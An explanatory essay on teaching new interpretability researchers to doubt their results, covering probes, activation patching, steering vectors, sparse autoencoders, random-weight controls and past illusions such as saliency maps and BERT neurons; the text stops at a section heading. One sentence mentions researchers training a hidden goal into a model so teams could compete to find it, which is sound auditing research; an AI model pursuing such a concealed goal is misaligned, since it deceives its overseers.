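# How new interpretability researchers are taught to doubt their own results

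## What beginners in interpretability do, and why their results mislead them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network produces its behaviour, using its weights and internal activations. The weights are numbers that training sets and that stay fixed afterwards. A large language model, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, has billions of them. The activations are the numbers the network computes, layer by layer, as it processes a particular input. Anyone with a copy of the model can read all of these numbers, but there is no reference that explains what they mean, so most work in the field consists of proposing a meaning for some of them and testing the proposal.

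Interpretability grew from a handful of people to potentially hundreds in about five years, Rob Wiblin said when introducing an interview with Neel Nanda for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, so most people in the field were beginners not long ago. Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at the AI company Google DeepMind, compares the work to biology because training, like evolution, produces intricate structure without any pressure to make it understandable to humans.

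### The basic techniques

Suppose a student claims to have found a direction for "happiness" inside a language model. At each layer, the model's activation for a token (a word or part of one) is a list of numbers, *a*, which can be pictured as a point in a high-dimensional space. A direction is another list of the same length, *d*. The usual hypothesis, as given in course notes from the Bau Lab at Northeastern University, is that the strength of a concept in an activation is the dot product *a · d*, found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results.

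The simplest way to get *d* is to average the activations over some happy texts and subtract the average over some unhappy texts. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, did a more careful version on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, including "happy", they had the model write twelve stories on each of a hundred topics. They then averaged the activations for each emotion, starting from the 50th token of each story, and subtracted the mean across emotions.

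A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict a property from a model's activations. The student gives it activations from happy and unhappy texts, and it finds the weighting of the activation values that best separates the two groups. That weighting is a direction, so a probe is a second way of getting *d*. A probe that works on new texts shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it.

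Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in its activations, by copying activations from one run into another and checking which of them change the output. The student might run "I passed the exam and I feel", save the activations, then run "I failed the exam and I feel" with one layer's activations replaced by the saved ones, and see whether "happy" becomes a likelier next word. The choice of prompts determines which parts of the model the experiment locates. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence locates the parts that deal with language.

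A steering vector is a direction *d* that a researcher adds to a model's activations *a* to change its behaviour. The activations become *a + αd*, where *α* sets the strength. If adding the vector makes the text cheerful, the direction has some causal influence on tone. Sofroniew and colleagues added their "blissful" vector while the model read descriptions of certain activities, and its preference for those activities rose by an average of 212 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. The "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

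A student who uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't have to choose a concept in advance. An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a list of thousands, and researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept. The student then searches the list for the one that stands for happiness.

People usually decide what a direction stands for by running a large body of text through the model and reading the passages that score highest on that direction, called its top-activating examples. If those passages are about weddings and exam results, the student labels the direction "happiness".

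### Why the work is easy to start and easy to get wrong

An interpretability student can test a hunch about happiness in minutes, without recruiting participants as a psychologist would have to. The student can download GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, and run it on a laptop or in a free online notebook. Free software libraries such as TransformerLens can record and overwrite activations in a few lines of code, and a chatbot can write the happy and unhappy texts. A follow-up experiment can be just as quick.

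Each of those experiments can also mislead the student. In an afternoon, the student can try a dozen layers, several token positions, two or three ways of computing the direction and many steering strengths. If twenty independent analyses each have a 5% chance of showing an effect by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Analyses of a single model are not independent, so that figure is only a guide, but students who keep the one plot that worked and forget the others cannot correct for how many they tried. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compared standard metrics and ways of corrupting the prompt, and found that the choice could change the interpretation.

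Probes can also mislead beginners, because a probe's perfect accuracy on the texts it learned from is not evidence that it has found anything meaningful. The smallest GPT-2 has 768 numbers per token at each layer. Given 64 texts, a probe with 768 weights can almost always find a direction that separates happy texts from unhappy ones without error, because it has more weights to adjust than texts to fit. It could do so even if the student had assigned the labels by tossing a coin.

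Beginners can also miss things that are there. Heimersheim and Nanda work through a hypothetical circuit in which either of two components is enough to produce the behaviour. If the behaviour were happiness, a student who copied "unhappy" activations into one component during a happy run would see no change, because the other component would still produce it, and would wrongly rule out the first. Copying from the happy run into the unhappy one would reveal both. If the model needed both components together, only copying from the unhappy run into the happy one would reveal them. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports patching experiments on sentences such as "the linguist will see the student", in which the place where a patch works moves from the subject of the sentence in early layers to the final token in late ones. A student who tests only one position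 in one layer may therefore report that something is absent when they have looked in the wrong place.

In much of machine learning, researchers would soon notice an error of this kind because they can check their results against known answers. Nobody has a set of correct answers for the directions in a language model, and creating one takes considerable effort. Nanda told 80,000 Hours, for example, that researchers at Anthropic trained a hidden goal into a model so that teams could compete to find it. Beginners rarely have anything like that to check their results against.

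"Happiness" is a plausible label when the top passages are about weddings and the steered text is cheerful, but "celebration", "good news about one's family", or even "exclamation marks" might fit too. The exclamation mark is among the tokens that the "sad" vector of Sofroniew and colleagues pushes down most strongly, alongside "excited" and "excitement". Mood and punctuation are correlated in human writing, so a method that averages over human-like writing can pick up either. Experienced researchers have published explanations of this kind and had to take them back, so we shouldn't expect beginners to avoid them by instinct.

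### The programmes and the advice posts

MATS is a research fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors, many from companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It runs for twelve weeks, mainly in Berkeley and London, pays $6,400 a month, and accepts technical researchers with no background in machine learning. Most fellows pursue an independent project, which they usually define with their mentor in the early weeks, and a research manager helps when it stalls. MATS says the programme began in late 2021. When it advertised its January 2027 cohort, it reported 631 alumni and more than 215 publications, so a newcomer's first serious claim about a model's internals may well be published.

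ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a coding course and in-person bootcamp for people entering technical AI safety. Its ninth run, for about 30 people, is scheduled for 5 October to 6 November 2026 in London. Participants program in pairs, build their own GPT-2, work through exercises on probes and steering vectors, and finish with a one-week project. The exercises are also online, so the course reaches far more people than attend in person. For instance, people can do the SAE exercises in ARENA's *Intro to superposition and sparse autoencoders* without having done any of the rest of the course.

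Anyone can read the advice posts. Nanda, who is also a MATS mentor, has written long guides to the field and to the research process. In 2026 the alignment researcher Lawrence Chan published three shorter pieces on the feedback he most often gives junior collaborators: *My most common advice for junior researchers*, about quick checks; *Common research advice 2*, about saying precisely what you mean; and *Common advice 3*, about asking "why" one more time. Most of this writing appears on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites where AI safety researchers discuss their work.

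### Four habits

The courses and posts differ in tone and detail, but four habits recur in them.

A sanity check is a quick test that a result must pass if the experiment measures what it is meant to measure. In *My most common advice for junior researchers*, Chan suggests looking at a typical example from the data, the outliers, and basic counts. He admits he once worked on a project in which the model's reasoning was accidentally switched off. He insists that the checks be quick, and he thinks someone who is still building a data pipeline three hours into a five-minute check has gone too far.

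For the happiness direction, the student can shuffle the labels, train the probe again and test it on fresh texts, where it should now do no better than chance. The student can also steer with a random direction of the same length as *d*. If the text turns just as cheerful, the effect is not specific to *d*. The student should also read the steered text in full, because incoherent text could still get a high score for the intended emotion. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports steering along an axis from joy to anger. Three blind raters agreed that the tone moved in the intended direction, and steering towards joy left the text fluent, but steering towards anger produced incoherent output full of garbled profanity.

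Trying to falsify one's own hypothesis, also called red-teaming a result, takes longer. The researcher deliberately looks for ways the finding could be false, then tests them. *Common advice 3* describes the underlying skill as connecting each hypothesis to observations that could count for or against it. If exclamation marks could explain the result instead of happiness, the student needs a happy text without them ("I got the job. I start on Monday.") and a miserable text with them.

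Sofroniew and colleagues ran a test of this sort. They changed only the number in the sentence "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", from safe doses to dangerous ones, and the emotion readings changed with it. Surface wording is an unlikely explanation, since the rest of the sentence stayed the same. Some of their other results are harder to interpret. The "loving" vector activated on all twelve of their test messages, including one about a break-in and one about an eviction notice. They took the reading just before the model's reply and suggest, plausibly, that it reflects a tendency to answer with empathy. A student who sees the happiness direction activate therefore has to ask whether it reflects the mood of the message or the mood of the answer the model is about to write.

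Cherry-picking means showing the examples that fit a claim best, knowingly or not, and the remedy is to show a random sample. Top-activating examples are the best-fitting ones by construction, so the student should also draw passages at random from the whole range of scores and judge them without seeing the scores. If the passages in the middle of the range are recipes and football reports, the label "happiness" describes only the extreme end of what the direction responds to. Random samples are just as useful for checking the raw material. Sofroniew and colleagues read ten randomly drawn stories for each of thirty emotions to check that the stories contained the emotion.

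A narrow claim names the model, the prompts and the intervention, and goes no further than the experiments behind it. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching results always depend on a particular set of prompts and don't show how the model behaves on other prompts. So "GPT-2 represents happiness" has to become something like "In the smallest GPT-2, adding this direction at layer 6 made the continuations of 40 prompts about everyday events more cheerful, according to blind raters, than adding a random direction of the same length." Another student could rerun this experiment and find the claim false. The narrower claim also doesn't imply that the model is happy. Sofroniew and colleagues, who have far more evidence than a beginner will have, state explicitly that their findings do not imply that the model has any subjective experience of emotion.

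## Misleading results that became warnings, 2018 to 2024

The habits that mentors now teach come partly from earlier misleading results. Between 2018 and 2023, three groups of researchers each tested a popular method for explaining neural networks in a setting where it should have failed, and got a convincing explanation anyway. The networks they studied (image classifiers, BERT and GPT-2) are old and small by today's standards, so the numbers can't be carried over to current models. Researchers still run versions of the checks, though.

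### Saliency maps of random networks

An image classifier gives a picture a score for each of many categories, such as "junco", a small American bird. A saliency map is a second picture of the same size, whose brightest pixels are meant to be those that mattered most to the score. The simplest kind is the gradient, ∂*S*/∂*x*, which measures how much a slight change to each pixel of the image *x* would change the score *S*. Gradient maps tend to look noisy, and by 2018 researchers had developed several variants that looked cleaner.

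In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that visual appeal had often guided the design of saliency map variants. They proposed two tests that don't depend on how a map looks.

In the weight test, the researchers replaced the network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working down until no learned weights were left. This took 17 steps on Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, and they compared the map at each step with the original. A network with random weights can't recognise a junco, so a map of what it relies on to recognise one should look quite different from the original map.

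In the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until its answers matched the shuffled labels for more than 95% of those images. The network could only have memorised the labels, and on new images it did no better than guessing. If its saliency maps look the same as those of a network trained on the true labels, the maps can't explain how either network connects an image to its label. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans, where an explanation that stays the same after someone randomly reassigns the diagnoses didn't depend on the relationship between scan and diagnosis.

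The plain gradient passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which highlights broad regions using activations from late in the network. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed. Guided Backpropagation computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, and Guided GradCAM multiplies the resulting map by the GradCAM map. In the weight test, the maps from both methods did not change, however much of the network was random. In the label test, the Guided Backpropagation maps did change, but they still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant, which would have looked plausible to someone who saw only the picture.

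Two other methods, integrated gradients and "gradient times input", gave mixed results. Both roughly multiply the gradient by the image, pixel by pixel. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so the product is zero there whatever the gradient is. The digit's shape therefore appears in the map even if the gradient is pure noise. On Inception v3, the outline of the bird was still visible after several blocks of the network had been randomized. The signs, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the category, were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were, but this was not visible from the brightness of the pixels alone.

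Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which highlights sharp changes in brightness without using a network or training data, on the same photographs. Its output closely resembled some of the saliency maps, especially those from Guided Backpropagation. People recognise birds by their outlines, so an outline looks like a good explanation of how a network recognises a bird.

Passing the tests shows only that a map depends on the network, and a wrong map could depend on it too. Whether a method passes may also depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports weight-randomisation tests on specially built images that contained more than one object, such as a digit and a shape. One network was trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided Backpropagation passed on these images. Its maps highlighted the object that determined the label,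 and they looked different from the maps of a random network. A claim that Guided Backpropagation failed therefore needs to specify the images and networks tested. The original finding still holds for those that Adebayo and colleagues used, and the 2021 result doesn't make a good-looking map any better as evidence.

### The call for falsifiable claims

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) of Facebook AI Research were the first to argue broadly, from cases like this one, that the field relied too heavily on intuition. They considered the trouble with saliency maps one symptom. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. "This map shows what the network looks at" is hard to falsify when nobody has said what a wrong map would look like.

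They list several obstacles. Researchers often had no specific hypothesis and no account of what results would count against one. They didn't check that what they measured, such as the behaviour of a single neuron, made any difference to what the network did. They relied on pictures rather than measurements, which invites cherry-picking. A striking picture can also give people a strong feeling of understanding even if it is inaccurate.

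Leavitt and Morcos's last complaint is that researchers rarely tested whether explanations helped people. When researchers did test this, the results were poor. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2017 experiment in which saliency maps didn't improve people's predictions of how a network would answer questions about images, and a 2020 experiment in which the maps helped only weakly.

Leavitt and Morcos call intuition essential for building understanding, but they wanted researchers to check it. In their opening example, most values drawn from a normal distribution (the bell curve) lie near the middle in one dimension, but almost none do in many dimensions. If we draw 768 independent numbers from a standard normal distribution, one for each number in an activation from the smallest GPT-2 model, and treat them as a point in space, the point's distance from the centre will nearly always be between 25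 and 30. Nearly all such points therefore lie in a thin shell around the centre. Most of us picture activations as a cloud of dots on a page, which leads us to wrongly expect many of them near the middle.

The same geometry can mislead researchers searching for the input that most activates a neuron. Leavitt and Morcos use Ferenc Huszár's example of a neuron that responds to images of random static. A program that generates the "optimal" image for this neuron may produce a plain grey square. The square lies at the centre of the distribution, where almost no real static is found, and nobody who saw it would guess what the neuron responds to.

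They also warned against reading too much into the real inputs that activate a neuron most strongly. People who do this tend to assume that the top examples represent everything the neuron responds to, that the neuron handles a well-defined part of the task, and that it is typical of the network. Six months later a group at Google published a case in which the top examples were badly unrepresentative.

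### One neuron, several concepts

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018, and researchers used it mainly to turn sentences into lists of 768 numbers. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues examined whether individual numbers in these lists, which they call neurons, stood for concepts. They judged this by looking at the sentences that gave each neuron its highest values.

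Neuron 221 in the last layer at first seemed easy to interpret. Among 164,246 questions from the website Quora, those that activated it most strongly asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. Among sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones were about historical events and began with a date. In a sample from online novels, the top sentences described characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. The three tests used the same model and neuron and differed only in the text.

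They named this an interpretability illusion, a term people now use for any result that seems to show how a model works but has another explanation. To find out how common it was, they drew sets of ten sentences from four collections (Quora, two samples of Wikipedia, and the novels) totaling 624,712 sentences. Some sets held the top ten sentences for a neuron, some the top ten for a random direction, and some ten random sentences. Two people judged each set without knowing which kind it was and recorded any pattern they saw.

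Both judges found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 82% of the sets for random directions. Without that comparison, the neuron figure would have been encouraging. The judges weren't simply seeing patterns everywhere, since they found one in only 14% of the sets of random sentences. Sentences at the far end of any direction tend to resemble one another. The average neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

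Bolukbasi and colleagues found three causes of the illusion. First, the collections differ so much that a simple classifier could usually identify which one a sentence came from using BERT's numbers, so the candidates for the top ten are different in each collection. Second, BERT places similar sentences close together. If one question about song lyrics is far out along some direction, its neighbours will be too, and the top ten will be about song lyrics even if the direction has nothing to do with them. Third, unusual sentences make this worse. One question about a Dr. Dre lyric containing the word "lolos" was in the top ten for 56 neurons. But the illusion persisted even when the most unusual tenth of the collection was removed.

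The last cause was a large difference between human judges doing the same task. One reported an average of 0.56 patterns per set, and another reported 1.6.

The paper also shows that some directions in BERT do keep a meaning from one kind of text to another, though reading the top ten sentences is a poor way to find them. A more demanding test checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common along a neuron's whole range. For 1.9% of the word-neuron pairs tested, this happened in all four collections of text. That share is small but far larger than chance would produce, and it included everyday words such as "can" and "is".

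They advised testing an interpretation on several datasets. The student with a happiness direction would try film reviews, recipes and court reports as well as the wedding stories that suggested the label. A random sample of examples, which later guides recommend, would help too, but if it is drawn only from Quora questions, it can't show whether the label holds for other kinds of text. The random directions are just as useful a check, because a student who finds a clear theme in eight out of ten SAE directions needs to know how many random directions would also have one.

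### A patch through an unused route

A natural response to the BERT result is to demand causal evidence, such as patching results. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) found in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this evidence can also mislead. Makelov and Lange did the work in the MATS fellowship, then called SERI MATS, with Nanda as their main supervisor, so this warning came from a programme for newcomers.

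Their subject was subspace patching, which copies only the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction (or a few directions) and leaves the rest alone. For a direction *v* of length 1, patching from run A into run B gives

*a*(patched) = *a*(B) + (*v · a*(A) − *v · a*(B)) *v*

Suppose the activation along a direction *d* is +1 in happy runs and −1 in unhappy ones, but nothing later in the model responds to *d*, so changing this activation has no effect on the output. Suppose also that there is a second direction *m*, at right angles to *d*. Changing the activation along *m* would alter the output, but on real text it is always 0. Makelov and colleagues call *d* causally disconnected and *m* dormant, and neither plays any part in how the model handles happiness.

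Now let *v* = (*d* + *m*)/√2, and patch along *v* from the happy run into the unhappy one. Writing each activation as a pair (amount along *d*, amount along *m*):

- The happy run is (1, 0), and its dot product with *v* is 1/√2.
- The unhappy run is (−1, 0), and its dot product with *v* is −1/√2.
- The difference between the two dot products is √2, so the patch adds √2 × *v*, which is (1, 1).
- The patched activation is (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

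The activation along *m* has gone from 0 to 1, a value it never has on real text, and the output changes. A student would see the model become more cheerful and conclude that *v* is where it represents happiness. Patching along *d* alone would have had no effect on the output, because the model doesn't respond to *d*, and neither would patching along *m* alone, because both runs have the value 0 there. Patching along *v*, which mixes the two, changes the output because it converts the difference between the runs along *d* into a change along *m*, so the information reaches the output by a route that the model wasn't using.

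Makelov and colleagues also built the smallest network that behaves this way. It takes a number *x*, computes three hidden values (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which is just *x*. The third value carries the signal, the first is disconnected from the output, and the second is dormant. Suppose we patch from a run with *x* = 5 into a run with *x* = 1. Replacing the third value changes (1, 0, 1) into (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5. Patching along the sum of the first two directions gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1, which is also 5, so the two patches can't be distinguished by output alone.

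To see whether this happens in real models, Makelov and colleagues looked at how the smallest GPT-2 completes sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Kevin Wang and colleagues had already traced how the model does this. In layers 7 and 8, attention heads, which move information between tokens, write a signal about the position of the repeated name, and other heads read that signal in layers 9 to 11. The layer 8 MLP, a block that processes each token separately, sits between these two groups of heads and, according to Wang's group, contributed almost nothing.

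Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the direction that, when patched, changes the output most in the desired way. They ran it in the layer 8 MLP and in the residual stream just after that layer. The residual stream is the running total to which every layer adds its output, and everything later in the model depends on it. The researchers patched between sentences with the names swapped and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name disappeared. At 100%, the model has no preference on average. Above 100%, it prefers the wrong name, and a negative figure means the patch strengthened its preference for the right one.

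| What the patch replaces | Layer 8 MLP | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the disconnected part | 0% | 13.9% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, all the patches that should work do, and their effects are similar in size. In the MLP, patching one direction appears to have a large effect, while patching the whole layer that contains it has a slightly negative one. Most of the direction's effect also depends on a part of it that provably cannot affect the output on its own. Such a part can exist because the MLP computes 3,072 numbers and then compresses them to 768, so at least 2,304 of its dimensions have no effect on anything later.

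Makelov and colleagues also used random weights as a control, as in the saliency tests. They ran DAS on the activations of a random MLP and added the resulting change to the real layer's output. They found a direction with an even larger effect than the one in the trained MLP. The random MLP had learned nothing about names, so a direction of this kind seems to depend on the layer's position between heads that write a signal and heads that read it, not on what the layer does.

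They found a similar pattern with facts. In a larger GPT-2, patching a single direction made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and again the effect vanished when they removed the disconnected part of that direction. They connected this to a method of editing facts by making a small change to an MLP's weights. Other researchers had been surprised that such edits worked even in layers where the fact didn't seem to be stored. We should expect this if an edit can activate a dormant pathway, so a successful edit is not evidence of where the model stores the fact.

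They recommended searching for directions in the residual stream, where nothing can bypass the patch, and looking for evidence beyond the final output. For example, they checked which heads write to the residual-stream direction and whether the later heads are sensitive to it.

### Whether it is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had invented DAS, rejected the word "illusion" altogether in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. The dispute was friendly. Makelov's group thanked Geiger for his pushback and for help writing parts of their paper, and Wu's group thanked all three members of Makelov's group for comments on a draft of the reply.

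Their main objection is that the test for an illusion also labels good explanations as illusions. In the three-value network, everyone agrees that the third value carries the signal. But the output depends on twice the second value plus the third, so the direction (0, 0, 1) splits into a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), which affects the output, and a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), which does not. Patching from *x* = 5 into *x* = 1 along the whole direction raises the output from 1 to 5. Patching with only the connected part raises it to 1.8, which is 80% less of an increase, so the correct explanation looks like an illusion by the standard of Makelov and colleagues.

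That figure depends on a convention. Wu and colleagues left the connected part at its own length, about 0.45, and claim in a footnote that rescaling it to length 1 would make the loss larger. When we work it through, however, the rescaled patch outputs exactly 5, with no loss. But the test can't separate the good direction from the bad one under either convention, because the supposedly illusory direction also gives 5 with rescaling and 2.6 without it. The toy network has a single output, so only one direction affects it, and any patch cut down to that direction and rescaled will have the full effect. In GPT-2's MLP, up to 768 dimensions can affect the output, so the test has a better chance of telling directions apart, and the residual-stream results suggest that it sometimes can.

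Wu and colleagues use the same example to argue more generally that there is no reason to expect the directions along which a network's activations vary to line up with the directions that later layers respond to. In real networks they usually won't, so a patch along almost any direction will include some disconnected part. They regard this as a fact about the geometry of networks that good methods should reveal. A network that computes *x* − *x* + *x* can be said to copy its input in two ways, and they think an explanation that picks out either copy has found something real.

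They also doubted the evidence from GPT-2. The patch along the MLP direction changed the model's answer to the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases. They were used to figures around 85% in their own work, so they took 4.2% as a failure to find anything. They thought the 46.7% figure was misleading, because a patch can remove half of a preference without changing the model's answer. For example, if a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25%, it removes half of the preference, but the model still gives the right name.

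That example doesn't fit GPT-2 very well. Before the patch, the model favoured the right name by about 33 to 1 on average. Removing 46.7% of that preference, measured in log-odds, would reduce it to roughly 6 to 1, which is a real change but rarely flips the answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued in advance that a single component shouldn't be expected to flip it, because four heads together write the signal.

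The objection to the Eiffel Tower experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that a direction fitted this way may only make the model return the other run's answer, and would probably fail on any other fact. In the names experiment, by contrast, Makelov and colleagues tested on names, places and sentence templates that DAS hadn't seen.

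Wu and colleagues repeated the names experiment and got results close to the original figures. Their patches produced the intended answer about 70% of the time in the residual stream and 4% of the time in the MLP. Like the original group, they concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about the position of the names, so neither group would accept a student's claim that GPT-2 stores this information in its layer 8 MLP.

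Researchers still disagree about why the claim would be wrong. Makelov and colleagues argue that the patch creates a route the model doesn't normally use. But they concede that it is hard to define the "true" explanation that an illusory one should be compared with. If the axes of their toy network are rotated, the illusory direction becomes the one that carries the signal. One could also describe the GPT-2 result as two meaningful directions whose effects normally cancel out. They think this unlikely, because exact cancellation should be rare and because a random MLP gives the same result. Their working assumption that components such as heads and MLPs are the right units for an explanation is reasonable, but their experiments don't establish it.

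*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) places more recent causal work closer to the standard Leavitt and Morcos set, with hypotheses that range from weakly to moderately falsifiable. According to the paper, a properly falsifiable claim about a fault in a model would need a stable causal unit, predictable effects from intervening on it, and clear criteria for success or failure. The dispute over patching shows how hard it is to find a stable unit. The two groups had nearly the same measurements but disagreed about whether the MLP contained anything to explain.

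### Random controls since then

Each of the three studies included a control that used random weights, shuffled labels, random directions or random sentences. Such controls are easy to run, and they don't require a set of correct answers, only a case where the method should find nothing, or at least nothing that training put there.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends both saliency tests to networks that locate and name objects in a picture. By 2025 researchers were also using the weight test, which had been used in 2018 to criticise other people's methods, to help support their own. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduces HiT, an image classifier designed to produce its own saliency maps, and compares the maps before and after randomising its layers. The similarity was low, as it should be.

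For language models, the warning that follows most directly from this one concerns sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE has too many directions for people to label by hand, so researchers often have another language model label each direction from the passages that activate it most. A model then uses the label to predict how strongly the direction will activate on other passages, and the direction's score is the accuracy of these predictions. A high average score looks like good evidence that the SAE has found the concepts used by the model being studied.

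Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) extended the weight test to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. Transformers are the type of network behind GPT-2 and nearly all current language models. The researchers applied SAEs to transformers with random weights and found that automated interpretability scores did not distinguish these models from trained ones.

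One likely reason is that a random transformer still processes real text. It treats the word "wedding" in much the same way each time, so an SAE can find a direction that activates on "wedding", and a language model can label it correctly. The label is accurate, but it describes the text rather than anything the transformer has learned. The BERT study found something similar on a smaller scale, where random directions had themes as often as neurons did.

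SAEs may still find something of interest in trained models, because two sets of directions can get the same score and differ in ways the score doesn't measure. An earlier version of the paper was called "Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers", which sounds like a verdict on SAEs. The present title is a more careful claim about a way of scoring them.

A student who uses an SAE to find a high-scoring happiness direction in GPT-2 can run the same control by repeating the whole procedure on a copy of the model with random weights. If the random copy also yields a "happiness" direction with a similar score, the score is no evidence that GPT-2 has learned anything about happiness. This takes longer than the five-minute checks that Lawrence Chan recommends, but it needs no new data and hardly any new code. Researchers were still working on the problem in February 2026,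 when *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders: Do SAEs Beat Random Baselines?* appeared. Its title echoes that of the 2018 saliency study.

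## The first guides and research programmes, 2022 to 2024

By late 2022, the saliency study, the BERT study and Leavitt and Morcos's call for falsifiable claims had all been published. The people who wrote the first guides for newcomers to mechanistic interpretability knew how easy it was to be misled, but they worried at least as much that readers would be too intimidated to start. Neel Nanda wrote most of these guides after leaving Anthropic. In early 2023, shortly before he joined DeepMind, the host of the podcast AXRP described him on the show as an independent researcher producing resources to help build the field.

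### Getting people to start

Neel Nanda and Jess Smith wrote their *Barebones Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability Prerequisites* (2022) for people who thought they were far from being able to contribute. They believed that most of these people wildly overestimate the skills they need. The prerequisites they listed were linear algebra, some probability and calculus, Python, the basics of a library for building neural networks, and a thorough understanding of how a transformer works. In an early version, they suggested that readers code and train their own tiny GPT-2 as a hard exercise. They later linked to a notebook with automatic tests so readers could check their code, but they gave no advice on how to check whether a claim about a model is true.

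Nanda's longer guide, *Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability*, was for people who had those skills or nearly had them. He wanted them to spend at least a third of their time writing code and experimenting with models, because a simple experiment on a small model takes minutes. He recommended Callum McDougall's tutorials, which ARENA later used too, and thought a reader who understood 80% of the solutions was ready to move on. After that, the reader could replicate a paper, survey the field or work on an open problem.

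For the last of these he supplied *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a series of posts that began in December 2022. He graded each problem by difficulty:

- A: a good problem for a beginner, who might finish it in a few days to two weeks.
- B: approachable for a beginner, but likely to take several weeks.
- C: harder or vaguer, perhaps enough for an internship of two or three months.
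- D: ambitious, with only a rough idea of how to do it.

One A-rated problem was to find out how often a neuron still activates when the text that activates it is cut short. Jay Bailey then put all the problems in one table, *Spreadsheet for 200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability*, where people could sort them, find collaborators and avoid duplicating work. Nanda condensed his advice in *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide*, written for a hackathon, for people who had only a weekend.

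Nanda had noticed that some newcomers thought they had to master the field before attempting any research, and he told them that the bar for starting was low. Others thought research should be easy and took getting stuck as a sign that they were unsuited to it. He told them that good research is a difficult skill that people usually take years to learn in a PhD. He advised both groups to choose a problem they found exciting and to be satisfied if they learned a lot, even if the project failed.

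In July 2024 Nanda added a note that he no longer recommended the list as a source of problems, partly because it did not mention sparse autoencoders, which had since become one of the field's more active areas.

### What the guides said about being wrong

*Concrete Steps* includes "Aggressively red-team your hypotheses" among its many tips. Nanda linked this advice to two mistakes he saw among junior researchers. The most common was to come up with an elaborate explanation for a behaviour that had a simple one. The next most common was to spend a long time setting up a powerful technique without noticing how it could mislead them.

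Nanda told readers to check first whether a behaviour could come from a few simple mechanisms that researchers had already found in tiny models. One is the bigram, where the model predicts the word that most often follows the current one. Another is induction, where the model finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts the word that followed it. Suppose a student gives a model a story containing "Anna was happy" and later "Anna was", and the model predicts "happy". The student might conclude that the model keeps track of Anna's mood, but induction explains the prediction equally well. The student can test this by changing the first sentence to "Anna couldn't stop smiling". If the model no longer predicts "happy", it was probably just repeating the earlier word. Nanda recommended making many small edits like this to see which ones break the behaviour.

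He also wanted people to read papers suspiciously, by loading the model a paper studies, trying to reproduce its claims, and asking which results seem most cherry-picked and where the technique would break. But he didn't want this to paralyse anyone, so they were free to use quick, unreliable methods to come up with ideas, as long as they didn't rely on them. If several such methods agreed, that could be fairly strong evidence, provided they weren't all flawed in the same way.

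In the techniques and tooling post of the *200 COP in MI* series, Nanda distinguished exploring, which means forming hypotheses, from verifying or falsifying, which means trying to break them. He thought good research involved switching regularly between the two. Some techniques suit one better than the other. A negative result can be as misleading as a positive one. For example, when a student deletes an attention head, a backup head may take over its function, making the deleted head look unimportant.

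Several of the problems in this post gave readers practice in doubting results. One was to find cases where a standard technique fails. Another, rated suitable for a beginner, was to replicate the interpretability illusion in small models, using Python code and web text. Others involved comparing neurons with random directions, and reading examples from the middle of a neuron's range as well as the top. Anyone who did these problems would have learned the main lessons of the BERT study by experience. But they were a handful among two hundred, and Nanda had told readers to pick whatever excited them.

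### Three modes of research

In a 2023 interview, The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda described three modes he used to try to balance confidence and doubt in his own work.

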